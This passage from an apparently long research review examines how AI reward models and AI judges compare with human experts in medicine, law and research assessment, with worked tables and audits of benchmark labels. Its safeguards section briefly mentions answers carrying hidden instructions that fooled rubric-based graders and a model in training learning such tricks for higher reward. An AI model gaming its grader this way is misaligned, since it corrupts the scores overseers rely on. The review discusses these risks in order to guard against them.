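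There is less work in the other two fields. In *Primus*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on security texts, which improved its security scores but lowered its score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, from 8.35 to 7.91. They then merged it with the original Llama in a ratio of 75 to 25. The conversation score recovered to 8.29 and the security scores held steady. They chose that ratio using the same tests they report, so the results may slightly overstate the benefit of merging. Song and Zheng report that no published studies have tested merging for law or cybersecurity, but since they missed this one, they may also have missed work on law.

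Merging works less well when the models' training overlaps or conflicts. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) compared six methods of merging publicly available fine-tuned models, using varying numbers of models. Only the simplest method, adding up the task vectors, reliably beat the starting model, and its average gain was generally below 1%. A developer who downloads a dozen medical models with different training can't expect averaging them to combine their strengths.

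### Whose standards the merged reward applies

A merged reward model may contain more medical knowledge, but it hasn't been trained on physicians' preferences about answers. Its scoring layer comes unchanged from general preference training. *DogeRM* used preferences from GPT-4 rather than human annotators for that training.

To see why this matters, imagine a scoring layer that gives 2 points for sound medical content and 1 for reassurance. (A real one combines thousands of numbers without such tidy meanings.) A general reward model judges the two ibuprofen answers like this:

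| Answer | Soundness before merging | Soundness after | Reassurance | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, warns of bleeding | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B, says a few days is safe | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Merging corrects the model's factual errors, and the dangerous answer drops to second place. But physicians with different tolerance for risk may disagree about which of two medically sound answers is better, such as one that urges a call to the doctor today and one that lists signs of bleeding to watch for. The merged model will score the more reassuring one higher, because reassurance still earns the same point.

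Real models don't separate knowledge from standards this neatly. Reward training also changes the transformer layers, and the merge keeps only 65% of those changes. The merge can therefore weaken the general annotator's standards without replacing them with a specialist's, which may partly explain the lower safety scores.

The merged model's scores also don't show when specialists disagree. If 60% of the specialist texts recommend treating a patient and 40% recommend waiting, the specialist model's next-token probabilities can reflect that split, but the merge discards the layer that produces them. Traces of the split may remain in the transformer layers, but the scoring layer isn't trained to use them and gives each answer a single number.

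Separate rewards for different groups of physicians could preserve such disputes, unless the developer merged those rewards. *Merge and Guide* (2025) shows that merging several models that predict rewards has roughly the same effect as averaging their predictions, so a sharp disagreement would become a middling score. Reward models that predict a range of scores might preserve more information, but *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) reports that averaging improved one such model and made another worse.

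### When knowledge is what's missing

Despite these limits, merging could still be very useful, because many reward errors are errors of knowledge. Someone who prefers the answer that calls ibuprofen safe probably doesn't want the mother to bleed, but doesn't know about the interaction and would change their choice if they did. Lay standards may even be preferable on questions of acceptable risk, where physicians have no special authority. But this defence needs a reward model trained on representative people's preferences, which GPT-4's labels don't provide.

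An experiment with physicians could show how far the defence holds. Researchers would merge a general reward model with a medical model from the same ancestor, using about 100 physician-labelled pairs to choose λ. They would then test the merged model on two kinds of new pairs. In the first, the answers share a style, but one contains a factual error that all the physicians recognise, such as a wrong dose. In the second, the physicians agree on the facts and the details of the case but still prefer different answers.

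The comparison would need at least three other reward models: the original, one merged with a maths model, and one trained on several thousand physician labels. If the medical merge beat the maths merge on factual errors and came close to the physician-trained model, merging would have added medical knowledge. If it did no better than the maths merge, any benefit would come from general reasoning. Scores on the pairs that physicians disagreed about would show whether the medical merge reflects their split or keeps favouring one side.

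The researchers would also have to train a language model against each reward and have physicians check its answers for serious errors.

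## AI graders of legal work against human examiners

An AI judge could take over some of this checking if it caught the errors that would make an expert reject an answer. Law is a good field for testing this because examiners already grade long written answers, and some exams have explicit rules about which errors fail a candidate outright.

### The Polish appeals exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. To join it, lawyers with at least five years' experience take a multiple-choice test and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set case. The judgment needs 50 of 100 points to pass, but one with a "cardinal error" fails regardless of its score.

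In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, take the 2025 exam. Unlike human candidates, the models could search past rulings and legal commentary. The official examining committee graded the models' judgments. GPT-4o then graded the same judgments, using the official point scheme and a 12-item answer key.

In the case, a public buyer rejected a company's bid because one document was incomplete. According to the answer key, Article 107(2) of the procurement law required the buyer to ask for the missing material first, so the company should win. Each cell in the table gives the committee's score, then GPT-4o's.

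| Category | Points available | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 20 | 18, 15 | 10, 18 | 1, 15 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0, 28 | 0, 28 | 0, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5, 27 | 8, 27 | 4, 25 |
| Logic of the ruling | 10 | 7, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 9 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 3, 8 |
| **Total** | 100 | **37, 88** | **30, 90** | **8, 85** |

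GPT-4o's totals were 51, 60 and 77 points higher than the committee's. The committee gave all three judgments fewer than 50 points, and all three also contained cardinal errors, but they would have passed comfortably on GPT-4o's scores. The committee's scores for the best and worst judgments differed by 29 points, while GPT-4o's differed by only five, and GPT-4o ranked Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's. Scores for legal provisions and analysis of the facts account for 47 to 50 points of the gap on each judgment.

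### What GPT-4o missed

All three judgments got the composition of the panel of judges wrong. GPT-4o had the correct composition in its answer key but never mentioned the mistake in its comments. Claude's judgment cited articles that don't exist, but GPT-4o described the provisions as "correctly referenced". In its judgment, GPT-4.1 invented a legal problem and supported it with irrelevant rulings. GPT-4o criticised that judgment for unclear headings, long sentences and thin explanations.

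Bielik's judgment misidentified the central legal issue. It relied on Article 107(3), which concerns when a bidder may not add documents, instead of Article 107(2). GPT-4o noticed this decisive error but gave it far too little weight, calling it a "minor discrepancy" and deducting two points. This may be partly because the instructions left out the rule that a cardinal error fails the judgment.

GPT-4o's scores would make a poor reward. It gave all three judgments 28 of 30 points for legal provisions, so a model that learned to apply the right law could gain only two more, while the committee would have given it up to 30. GPT-4.1 could gain more from GPT-4o by improving the structure of its judgment, which was worth another five points.

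The study covers only three judgments on one case. The committee knew that AI had written them, although its members said the judgments were so poor that this made no difference. GPT-4o didn't grade any human candidates, so we can't tell whether it would have scored a good judgment higher than these. It is also an old model, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Three judgments are far too few to support Karp and colleagues' conclusion that language models are fundamentally incapable of replacing a human judge.

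### How far human examiners disagree

A committee's grade is also an uncertain standard. *SoK* (Nagl, October 2026), a systematic review of legal grading, collects the evidence on how much examiners differ. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays. The reliability (intraclass correlation) was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. In a German study, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 practice exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale where 4 is a pass.

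A standard formula relates these two kinds of reliability. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.58 and k = 17, the formula gives the 0.96 in the American study. If one grader's reliability is 0.63, as in a recent German test, three graders together reach 0.84, and six are needed to pass 0.90. A dependable legal grade can therefore take several times as many expert hours as a grade from one person. The formula also treats all disagreement as noise, whether it comes from a careless grader or from one with a different but reasonable view of the law.

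Some of the disagreement is noise. Nagl cites studies in which longer answers, neater handwriting and more legal jargon earned higher grades, and others in which graders moved towards a grade they had already seen. Clear instructions help. In one comparison of two groups of German graders, the highest and lowest grades were 5.25 points apart in the group without a point scheme and 2.94 points apart in the group with one.

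### Newer AI judges

*LexRubric* asks its AI judge much narrower questions than Karp and colleagues asked GPT-4o. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, decides whether an answer meets each of about 19 yes-or-no criteria, and a separate calculation adds up the points. One legal question concerns a car that its owner has mortgaged to B, pledged to C and left with D, a repairer the owner hasn't paid. The rubric gives 10 points for the correct order of payment (D, then B, then C) and 8 for each of two supporting reasons. An answer that made the decisive error of putting the repairer last would miss at least 18 of these 26 points and also incur a penalty.

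To check the judge, three legal experts marked answers by six models to 50 questions. On average, the judge agreed with an expert on 79.4% of criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589. *LexRubric* doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another, so we can't tell whether a second expert would have agreed with the first more closely than the judge did.

The narrower criteria seem to separate writing quality from legal accuracy. GPT-5.2's answers scored 86% for clarity and structure but only 38% for legal accuracy. In the Polish exam, by contrast, GPT-4o gave high marks for both.

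*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) compared an AI judge with human graders on 15 German exam cases. The comparison used three solutions per case, one by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI, and one by AI alone. Three human reviewers graded each solution blind. The AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, received a reference solution and ten general criteria, such as whether the solution applied the law to the facts.

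| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the judge and the reviewers' average | 0.76 |
| Judge's average bias, on a 100-point scale | −0.01 |
| Judge's average error, on the 18-point scale | 2.7 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest reviewer, on the 18-point scale | 5.2 |
| Agreement on pass or fail (kappa) | 0.60 |

The near-zero bias shows that AI judges don't always inflate legal grades. But if half the solutions deserve to pass, a kappa of 0.60 means the judge and the reviewers disagree on about one solution in five.

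Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. They left out one reviewer at a time and checked whether the judge agreed with the remaining reviewers about as well as the omitted one did, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. On human-written solutions, the judge matched three of the five reviewers, which was enough to pass. A second version of the test used the grade given by the case's author as the standard. The judge again matched three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but none on AI-written ones.

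The second version matters more for training, because the answers scored in training are AI-written. All six AI judges did worse on these answers than on human-written ones. But the estimates are very imprecise because there were so few reviewers and solutions. The 95% confidence interval for the three-in-five result runs from 15% to 95%.

### How high agreement can hide a decisive error

None of these figures measures how often a judge catches an error that should fail an answer. Like accuracy on preference labels, agreement on criteria can stay high even when a judge misses every serious error. If an examiner marks 100 judgments on 20 criteria each, and ten of them contain a fatal error covered by one criterion, an AI judge that misses all ten errors but otherwise matches the examiner still agrees on 99.5% of marks.

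Rankings also hide such errors, because each model's position depends on its average over many answers, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The judge in *LexRubric* differed from the experts on about a fifth of criteria, but put pairs of models in the same order as an expert 90% of the time. Three other AI judges agreed with it on about 99% of pairs, but that comparison covered 18 models, including some very weak ones that any judge would put at the bottom. AI judges can also make the same mistakes as each other, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

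A grading error that is the same for every answer doesn't affect their ranking. If GPT-4o had added 51 points to each of the committee's scores, the three Polish judgments would have received 88, 81 and 59. The order would have matched the committee's, with a perfect correlation, but all three would have passed. Such inflation does no harm in training that compares a model's answers with one another, as rubric training often does. Missing a legal error is worse, because it raises the scores of only the answers that contain the error.

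Developers who want to know whether an AI judge catches fatal errors should test this directly, for example by collecting answers that experts have failed and reporting how many the judge passes. For this reason, Nagl asks for wrong passes and wrong fails to be reported separately.

### Two sound answers and one model answer

When no rule settles a legal question, two people can have good arguments for opposite conclusions. German examiners must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, although they can give fewer points for weaker arguments. A later court ruling can show which lawyers correctly predicted who would win a case, but it doesn't show that the losing argument was unsound.

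Suppose a seller offers a machine by email and says the offer is open until Friday. The buyer's acceptance reaches the seller's inbox at 9 p.m. on Friday. The seller reads it on Monday and refuses to deliver. Suppose also that the courts haven't decided whether an email arrives when it reaches the inbox or when a business would normally read it.

The examiner's model answer takes the first view, that the acceptance was in time, and concludes that there is a contract and the buyer can claim damages. Answer 1 does the same. Answer 2 argues that businesses don't normally read email at 9 p.m., so the acceptance was late and there is no contract. It then considers whether the late email was a new offer that the seller could accept, and correctly says that the seller refused it.

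The rubric gives 3 points for discussing when an email arrives, 1 for concluding that the acceptance was in time, and 6 for working out the damages. Each answer includes everything its own line of reasoning requires.

| Rubric | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model answer only | 10/10 | 3/10 |
| Credit for any conclusion that follows from the reasons | 10/10 | 4/10 |
| Same, but leaving out damages if there is no contract | 10/10 | 4/4 |
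| Same, but with 6 points for the new-offer question instead of damages | 10/10 | 10/10 |

Answer 2 fails under the first rubric because it takes the other side of an open question. Accepting either conclusion helps very little, because most of the points are for damages, which Answer 2 never discusses. Leaving damages out of the rubric gives Answer 2 full marks, but it would also give full marks to an answer that stopped after saying the acceptance was late. The last rubric is fair if the new-offer question is as demanding as the damages question, and the examiner has to decide whether it is. The examiner could also ask every candidate to work out the damages assuming there was a contract.

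The grade also depends on why an answer omits the damages. A third candidate might misread the deadline as Thursday, conclude that the acceptance was late, and therefore leave out the damages. The misreading is a mistake, but German exam law forbids deducting points again for later steps that follow from it. Nagl found no study that tested an AI grader of legal answers on steps that follow from an earlier mistake or on defensible alternatives.

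AI judges seem to handle alternative solutions and interpretations badly. In the German test, Nagl and colleagues found that the judge and the reviewers disagreed mostly about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference solution's. Nagl also describes a study of Thai bar exams in which three examiners graded differently where the rules gave no guidance. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores that fit or nearly fit the majority's interpretation, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible. Adding more AI judges to such a panel would not have recovered the minority view.

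In training, the first rubric would reward the model for always finding a contract. A seller who asked that model for help might never hear the argument that a competent lawyer would make and that could win the case.

### What a rubric for the task adds

Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to bring AI grades closer to human grades. In one study of German exams, giving GPT-5 a grading scheme and a sample solution raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises larger differences more. The grading scheme helped more than the sample solution. But the same materials lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so developers have to test each AI grader with its rubric.

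On four American law school exams, GPT-5's scores correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professor's rubric. Having it score each part of the rubric separately brought no further gain.

GPT-4o had an answer key for the Polish case, but the point scheme it used was general. It could award up to 30 points for "legal provisions", and the instructions did not tie those points to Article 107(2). A rubric written for the case could have made most of those points depend on that article.

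Rubrics can also do worse than simple preferences. According to Nagl, the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* graded answers that its researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The lawyers' preferences between pairs of answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. GPT-5.4 also did better with pairs (0.38) than with the rubric (0.20). The researchers had made the weaker answers worse in every respect, which favors judging by overall impression. Rubrics may do better when one answer is well written but wrong about the law.

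### Safeguards for AI grading

Nagl proposes seven safeguards:

| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Rubric for the task | An examiner writes or approves it in advance, with credit for arguments, alternative routes and a list of fatal errors |
| Evidence | The judge quotes a passage for every credit, and a program checks that the answer contains it |
| Planted tests | The judge grades answers with known faults before it grades real ones |
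| Repeated runs | Researchers measure how much scores change between runs, judges and versions of the rubric |
| Independent human grades | Researchers compare the judge with blind human graders, and the graders with one another |
| Referral to the examiner | The judge flags doubtful answers, and the examiner reads every answer and decides the grade |
| Records and data protection | The system logs each grade and every change, and protects candidates' data |

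The quotation check wouldn't have exposed the invented articles in Claude's judgment, because they did appear in it. A program that looked up each citation in the statute would have caught them. A test judgment containing a deliberately false citation could also have revealed GPT-4o's weakness before anyone relied on its grades. We don't know whether listing the fatal errors would have been enough, since GPT-4o might still have classed one as minor.

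Planted tests should also include answers with hidden instructions to the grader. Nagl cites a study in which such instructions succeeded in 56.9% of attempts against graders that used rubrics. A model in training could discover similar tricks by chance and receive a higher reward for them.

Having an examiner read every answer, as German law requires for graded exams, takes more expert time than any other safeguard. This isn't practical in training, where a model may write tens of thousands of answers. Experts could read a sample instead, including answers the judge scored highly, because its confident mistakes wouldn't be flagged for review. Referring only doubtful cases to experts may not save much time. In one calculus exam, people had to grade about 70% of the items to keep the results as accurate as human grading.

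Nagl considers AI grading ready to give practice feedback and compare models, but when a grade counts, ready only to assist the examiner. Nagl develops AI graders and led the work on BenGER, and acknowledges that this may bias the review in favour of rubrics.

### Choosing between research proposals

Legal graders can at least check an answer against a statute. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task with much less to check against. An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

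At first, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterward, but agreement was 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs for which a researcher had a confident preference and the scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time.

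To produce those labels, four researchers spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes discussing each group of five research questions. The 45 questions took about 90 hours of expert time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final test. The selection leaves out the proposals that researchers found hardest to judge.

The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. Some judges changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on this.

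Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test had only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too wide to rank the models precisely. The labels also record only which proposals researchers preferred, and a rejected one might have led to better research.

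## AI-made labels in clinical calculation, rechecked by physicians

Medical scores are much easier to check than research proposals. For example, a doctor can estimate how likely a patient is to return to hospital by adding up the LACE score. A four-day stay counts for 4 points, an emergency admission for 3, a moderate burden of other illness for 2 and two recent emergency visits for 2, for a total of 11. Once a developer knows the answer is 11, a program can reward a model for reaching it, without an AI judge. But someone first has to work out the answer from the patient's notes, and physicians have done this for only a few hundred cases at a time.

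*MedCalc-Bench*, a 2024 test of such calculations, has about 11,000 cases because language models did most of the reading. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 matched notes from published case reports with 55 common calculators. GPT-4 then extracted the facts each calculator needs, such as age or blood sodium, and hand-written programs used these facts to compute the answer, called the reference label. A model's numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label. Researchers have used the labels for training as well as testing, so GPT-4's reading mistakes can make the reward wrong.

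### How the audit worked

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check all 1,047 test cases in two stages, and reserved physician review for a third (*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, 2025).

In the first stage, the researchers gave Gemini each label with the facts and the rule behind it. They let it search the web for the correct rule and told it to flag only clinically meaningful errors. Gemini checked each case five times, and the researchers counted a label as suspect if at least four runs flagged it. This gave 279 suspect labels (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculators.

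In the second stage, Gemini received only the notes and the question, so the original label couldn't influence it. It worked out the answer with web search and Python, or returned "unknown" if the notes didn't contain enough information. The researchers generally accepted a new label only if four of five runs agreed.

| Result of the second stage | Test cases |
|---|---|
| New label within 5% of the original | 601 |
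| New label outside that range | 220 |
| New label is "unknown" | 66 |
| Too little agreement between runs for a new label | 160 |

The 220 and 66 doubtful labels add up to 286, or 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues find the similar totals in the two stages reassuring. This is weak support because the same model did both checks and similar totals can come from different cases.

### What was wrong with the labels

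Some labels rested on misread facts. One question asked for a patient's anion gap, a measure of acid build-up in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The notes gave no albumin level, but GPT-4 took the haemoglobin value of 17.1 g/dL for albumin, which is physiologically impossible. The label follows from that mistake:

anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate = 136 − 101 − 5 = 30

corrected gap = 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75

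A gap of 30 is dangerously high and fits this patient, whose blood was severely acidic. A gap of −2.75 would mean no build-up. Training would give full credit to a model that repeated GPT-4's mistake and no credit to one that pointed out the missing albumin.

In other cases, the program was wrong. For the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, it counted one item twice, which made the score too high. A third group of questions had no answer. One asked for a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but this patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

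The creators of *MedCalc-Bench* describe the test cases as manually reviewed, so a human check had already let these errors through.

### The physicians' review

Three physicians among the paper's authors then recalculated 50 of the 286 disputed cases, one physician per case. The review was single-blind, and the physicians worked out each score from the notes instead of choosing between the two labels.

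The physician's answer matched the new label in 37 cases and the original label in 10. If the original labels were also right in a fifth of the other disputed cases, about 229 of the 286 disputed labels were wrong, or 22% of the test set. So 27% is a less certain minimum than Ye and colleagues suggest, although the 160 cases without a new label, which they left out of the later tests, may contain more errors.

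When a physician's correction showed that Gemini had consistently misapplied a calculator, the researchers also revised the labels it had produced with that calculator for other patients.

Some disputes had no single right answer. Notes often covered several weeks, and the question didn't specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Official rules also differ. 70 mg of methadone a day is equivalent to 840 mg of morphine under older US guidance, which some states still publish, and to 329 mg under current guidance. Adding the date or the guideline to the question would settle these disputes. Only one physician reviewed each case, so we can't tell how often two would have disagreed.

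### Does training on better labels make a better model?

Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 cases. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching Gemini's new ones, and kept everything else the same.

They also tested both copies on two revised versions of the benchmark and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) describes one of the revisions, MedCalc-Bench Verified, as the maintained successor with corrected labels. The ranges in the table come from two settings for generating answers.

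| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 887 cases, scored against the new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| 50 disputed cases, scored against physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | 61.6–62.3% | 63.0–64.2% |
| MedCalc-Bench version 1.2 | 62.9–63.0% | 63.1–64.1% |
| MedQA | 78.2% | 78.4–79.2% |

The first row overstates the benefit because Gemini supplied both the new training labels and the test answers. If Gemini tends to use the values from admission when a question gives no date, a model that learns to do the same scores higher, whether or not a physician would agree with that choice.

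The physicians' answers avoid this problem, and there the gap is even larger, at 13.5 points. But those 50 cases all came from the disputed group, where the choice of label matters most. If the same gap held for all 286 disputed cases and there was no gap elsewhere, the average over the 887 cases would be:

13.5 × 286 / 887 = 4.4 points

That is half the reported gap. The estimate is rough, since 13.5 points on 50 cases is a difference of only about seven cases.

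Part of the gap may also come from learning when not to answer. The correct reply was "unknown" in 66 of the 887 cases, or 7.4%. The original labels never reward that reply, so these cases could account for up to 7.4 points of the gap. Recognising an unanswerable question is valuable in medicine, but it is a different skill from calculating accurately.

On the outside tests, the gap was never more than 1.9 points. Ye and colleagues suggest that a small model can't carry much of its training over to other tasks. That could explain the result on MedQA, but the other two tests consist of the same kind of calculation the model was trained on. Better labels probably improved the model, by a few points at most on typical cases and by more on disputed ones.

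The changed answer key also makes published scores hard to compare. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* ranks the 71.4% score second, behind a 73.95% that was scored against the original labels. Ye and colleagues scored the same answers from four leading models against both sets of labels, and all four models did substantially worse against the original set.

One likely reason so many bad labels did so little damage is that GRPO only compares a model's answers with one another. If the label is an implausible value such as −2.75, probably none of the eight answers to the question matches it, so none gains an advantage. Systematic errors, such as counting an item twice, are more harmful because a model can learn to repeat them.

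### Sending experts the least certain labels

The audit is one example of a general method in which AI labels everything and experts recheck only the labels that look doubtful. To find those labels, Ye and colleagues looked for disagreement between two AI-made labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to preference labels and uses a reward model to find the doubtful ones.

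First, GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on its choices. They then calculate a margin for each pair:

margin = r(answer GPT-4o chose) − r(answer GPT-4o rejected)

A large positive margin means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned. If the margin is negative, the model scores the rejected answer higher even after training on the label, so the label may be wrong.

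When the researchers sort the pairs by margin, the curve bends sharply at two points. Labels above the upper bend are mostly right, and labels below the lower bend are often wrong. If the upper bend is at a margin of 3, the method automatically reverses labels with margins below −3, and people start labelling from that point.

The researchers train the next reward model on several copies of each human label and on the AI labels with the higher margins, leaving out a band of doubtful AI labels. They repeat this process for several rounds on a quarter of the data, then use the final reward model to label the rest.

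They tested the method on conversations with an assistant and on summaries of online posts. The table shows how often the labels or the reward model matched human preferences.

| | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Reward model after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Pairs that people labelled | 6% | 7% |

For conversations, human labels on randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy only about a sixteenth as much per label as those on deliberately chosen pairs. In a separate five-round test on conversations, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. A version that neither added the extra copies nor left out the band raised it only to 75.8%.

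A language model trained on the resulting labels beat its starting version in 58.1% of conversations, according to an AI judge. When trained on human labels for every pair, it won 55.7%. Xu and colleagues think their method did better because it removes noisy human labels.

The method could save specialists a lot of time. At five minutes per preference, a lawyer would need about 830 hours to label 10,000 pairs, but only about 50 hours to label 6% of them. However, Xu and colleagues did not test specialist questions, and their method assumes that each pair has one right answer. A label that reflects a defensible minority view conflicts with the general pattern just as a mistake does, so the method may reverse or drop it before any expert sees it.

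### Errors that all the checkers share

The method also misses mistakes that an AI annotator makes consistently. Suppose GPT-4o nearly always treats ibuprofen as safe with warfarin. The reward model learns the same mistake, so the wrong labels get large positive margins and stay in the training set. If GPT-4o labeled one such pair correctly, that label would look like the error, and the method might reverse it.

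Xu and colleagues have people check some labels with large margins, but these checks cover fewer than 0.1% of all pairs, which is fewer than ten in a set of 10,000. If 2% of the labels with large margins contained the shared error, ten random checks would miss it 82% of the time.

Repeated runs of one model have the same weakness. If each of Gemini's five runs independently made the same mistake on 20% of cases, at least four would be wrong in only 0.7% of cases. If all five misunderstood the same 20%, the vote would accept every error. The physicians disagreed with 13 of the 50 new labels they checked, although Gemini's runs had largely agreed on all of them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't catch errors caused by a scoring rule that Gemini consistently misinterprets.

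Coming from a different developer probably helped Gemini find GPT-4's mistakes, as did its access to search and Python. But no physician in the blind review checked any of the 601 cases where the two labels agreed, so nobody knows how many mistakes the two models share. If physicians checked a random sample of 50 of these cases and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 6%. That would take roughly as much time as the blind review.

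### How well researchers check medical AI judges

Few studies of medical AI judges could detect errors that a judge shares with the model it grades. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies, three of which used a judge's scores to train a model. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. Only one tested whether judges favour long answers, a bias that is a serious weakness in a reward. The review's main warning is that a judge and the model it grades may have learned from the same material, so high agreement between them can reflect "shared ignorance".

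Li, Li and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies. In the studies that compared LLM judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, though it varied widely between tasks. The smaller review shows a similar range, from 0.82–0.93 for structured documentation to 0.47–0.71 for complex reasoning. On complex reasoning, physicians agreed with one another about as little as they did with the judges, as was also the case in HealthBench's grader test.

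An AI judge and a clinician may reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether answers to patients' questions left out important information. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission only 24.6% of the time and entirely different ones 30.2% of the time. In one example, the clinician wanted the answer to warn a pregnant woman about dropping weights on her abdomen. The AI judge instead cited missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Both points seem reasonable, but a developer who revised the answer to satisfy the judge would leave out the clinician's warning.

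The judges were also poor at choosing answers for clinicians to review. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have to read 90–92% of all the answers, about as many as if they picked at random. Gemini's recalculation was far more useful, since physicians found the original label wrong in 40 of the 50 disputed cases they checked. A second model can independently apply the rule for a calculation, but no such rule determines what a complete answer must contain.

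These results are limited because they rely partly on AI grading. GPT-5 Mini checked whether the reasons matched, and GPT-4.1 labeled HealthBench answers as incomplete by applying physicians' criteria. The judges were GPT-5 Mini and two older open models, so newer models may do better.

### Correcting the AI or deferring to it

Targeted review also depends on experts correcting the AI when it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people recruited online, who answered difficult questions with help from GPT-4. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time, and its actual accuracy was 75%. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it.

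Reading both arguments made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. If a model is right three times in four, a one-point loss in accuracy on the questions it gets right cancels a three-point gain on those it gets wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of that model's errors but overturns 15% of its correct answers ends up 73.75% accurate, slightly below the 75% they would get by accepting every answer.

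In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, and some also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, so people may still defer to an AI's answer after looking for evidence.

Physicians should do better than these participants because they know more about the subject. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that people probably improved on the model's answers because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage the researchers expect to shrink as models improve. That advantage may already be small for some medical questions. Physicians who edit AI-drafted rubrics also see the AI's suggestions before forming their own view.

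Ye and colleagues had physicians review Gemini's work both openly and blind. After the first stage of the audit, one physician chose seven flagged cases from his own field, read Gemini's criticisms of the labels and agreed with all seven. In the blind review, physicians disagreed with about a quarter of Gemini's new labels. The cases and tasks differed, so the results don't prove that the first physician deferred to Gemini, but only the blind review could rule out deference. Recalculating a score takes longer than approving one, so a developer with few physician hours might use blind review for a random sample and let physicians see the AI's work on the rest.

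## Weighting surgeons by their calibration on known questions

When an elderly patient breaks a hip, surgeons usually operate, but they may recommend comfort care instead if the patient is very frail and near the end of life. The choice depends partly on how likely the patient is to die within 30 days of an operation, and doctors' estimates of this risk vary widely. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, Bui, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2024) described 16 hypothetical patients to Dutch trauma surgeons and surgical trainees. For two of the patients, the estimates ranged from 15% to 95%.

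Nobody can look up the risk for a hypothetical patient the way a physician can recalculate a clinical score from the notes. Bui and colleagues therefore tested the participants on similar questions with known answers and gave more weight to those who did well. They followed the classical model, a widely used form of structured expert judgment that Roger Cooke developed from the late 1980s onward.

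### How the classical model works

Experts answer target questions, which the organisers need answered, and seed questions, which test the experts' calibration. For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers that the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. These are the 5th, 50th (median) and 95th percentiles. A surgeon asked what share of a group of patients died might answer 6%, 10% and 18%.

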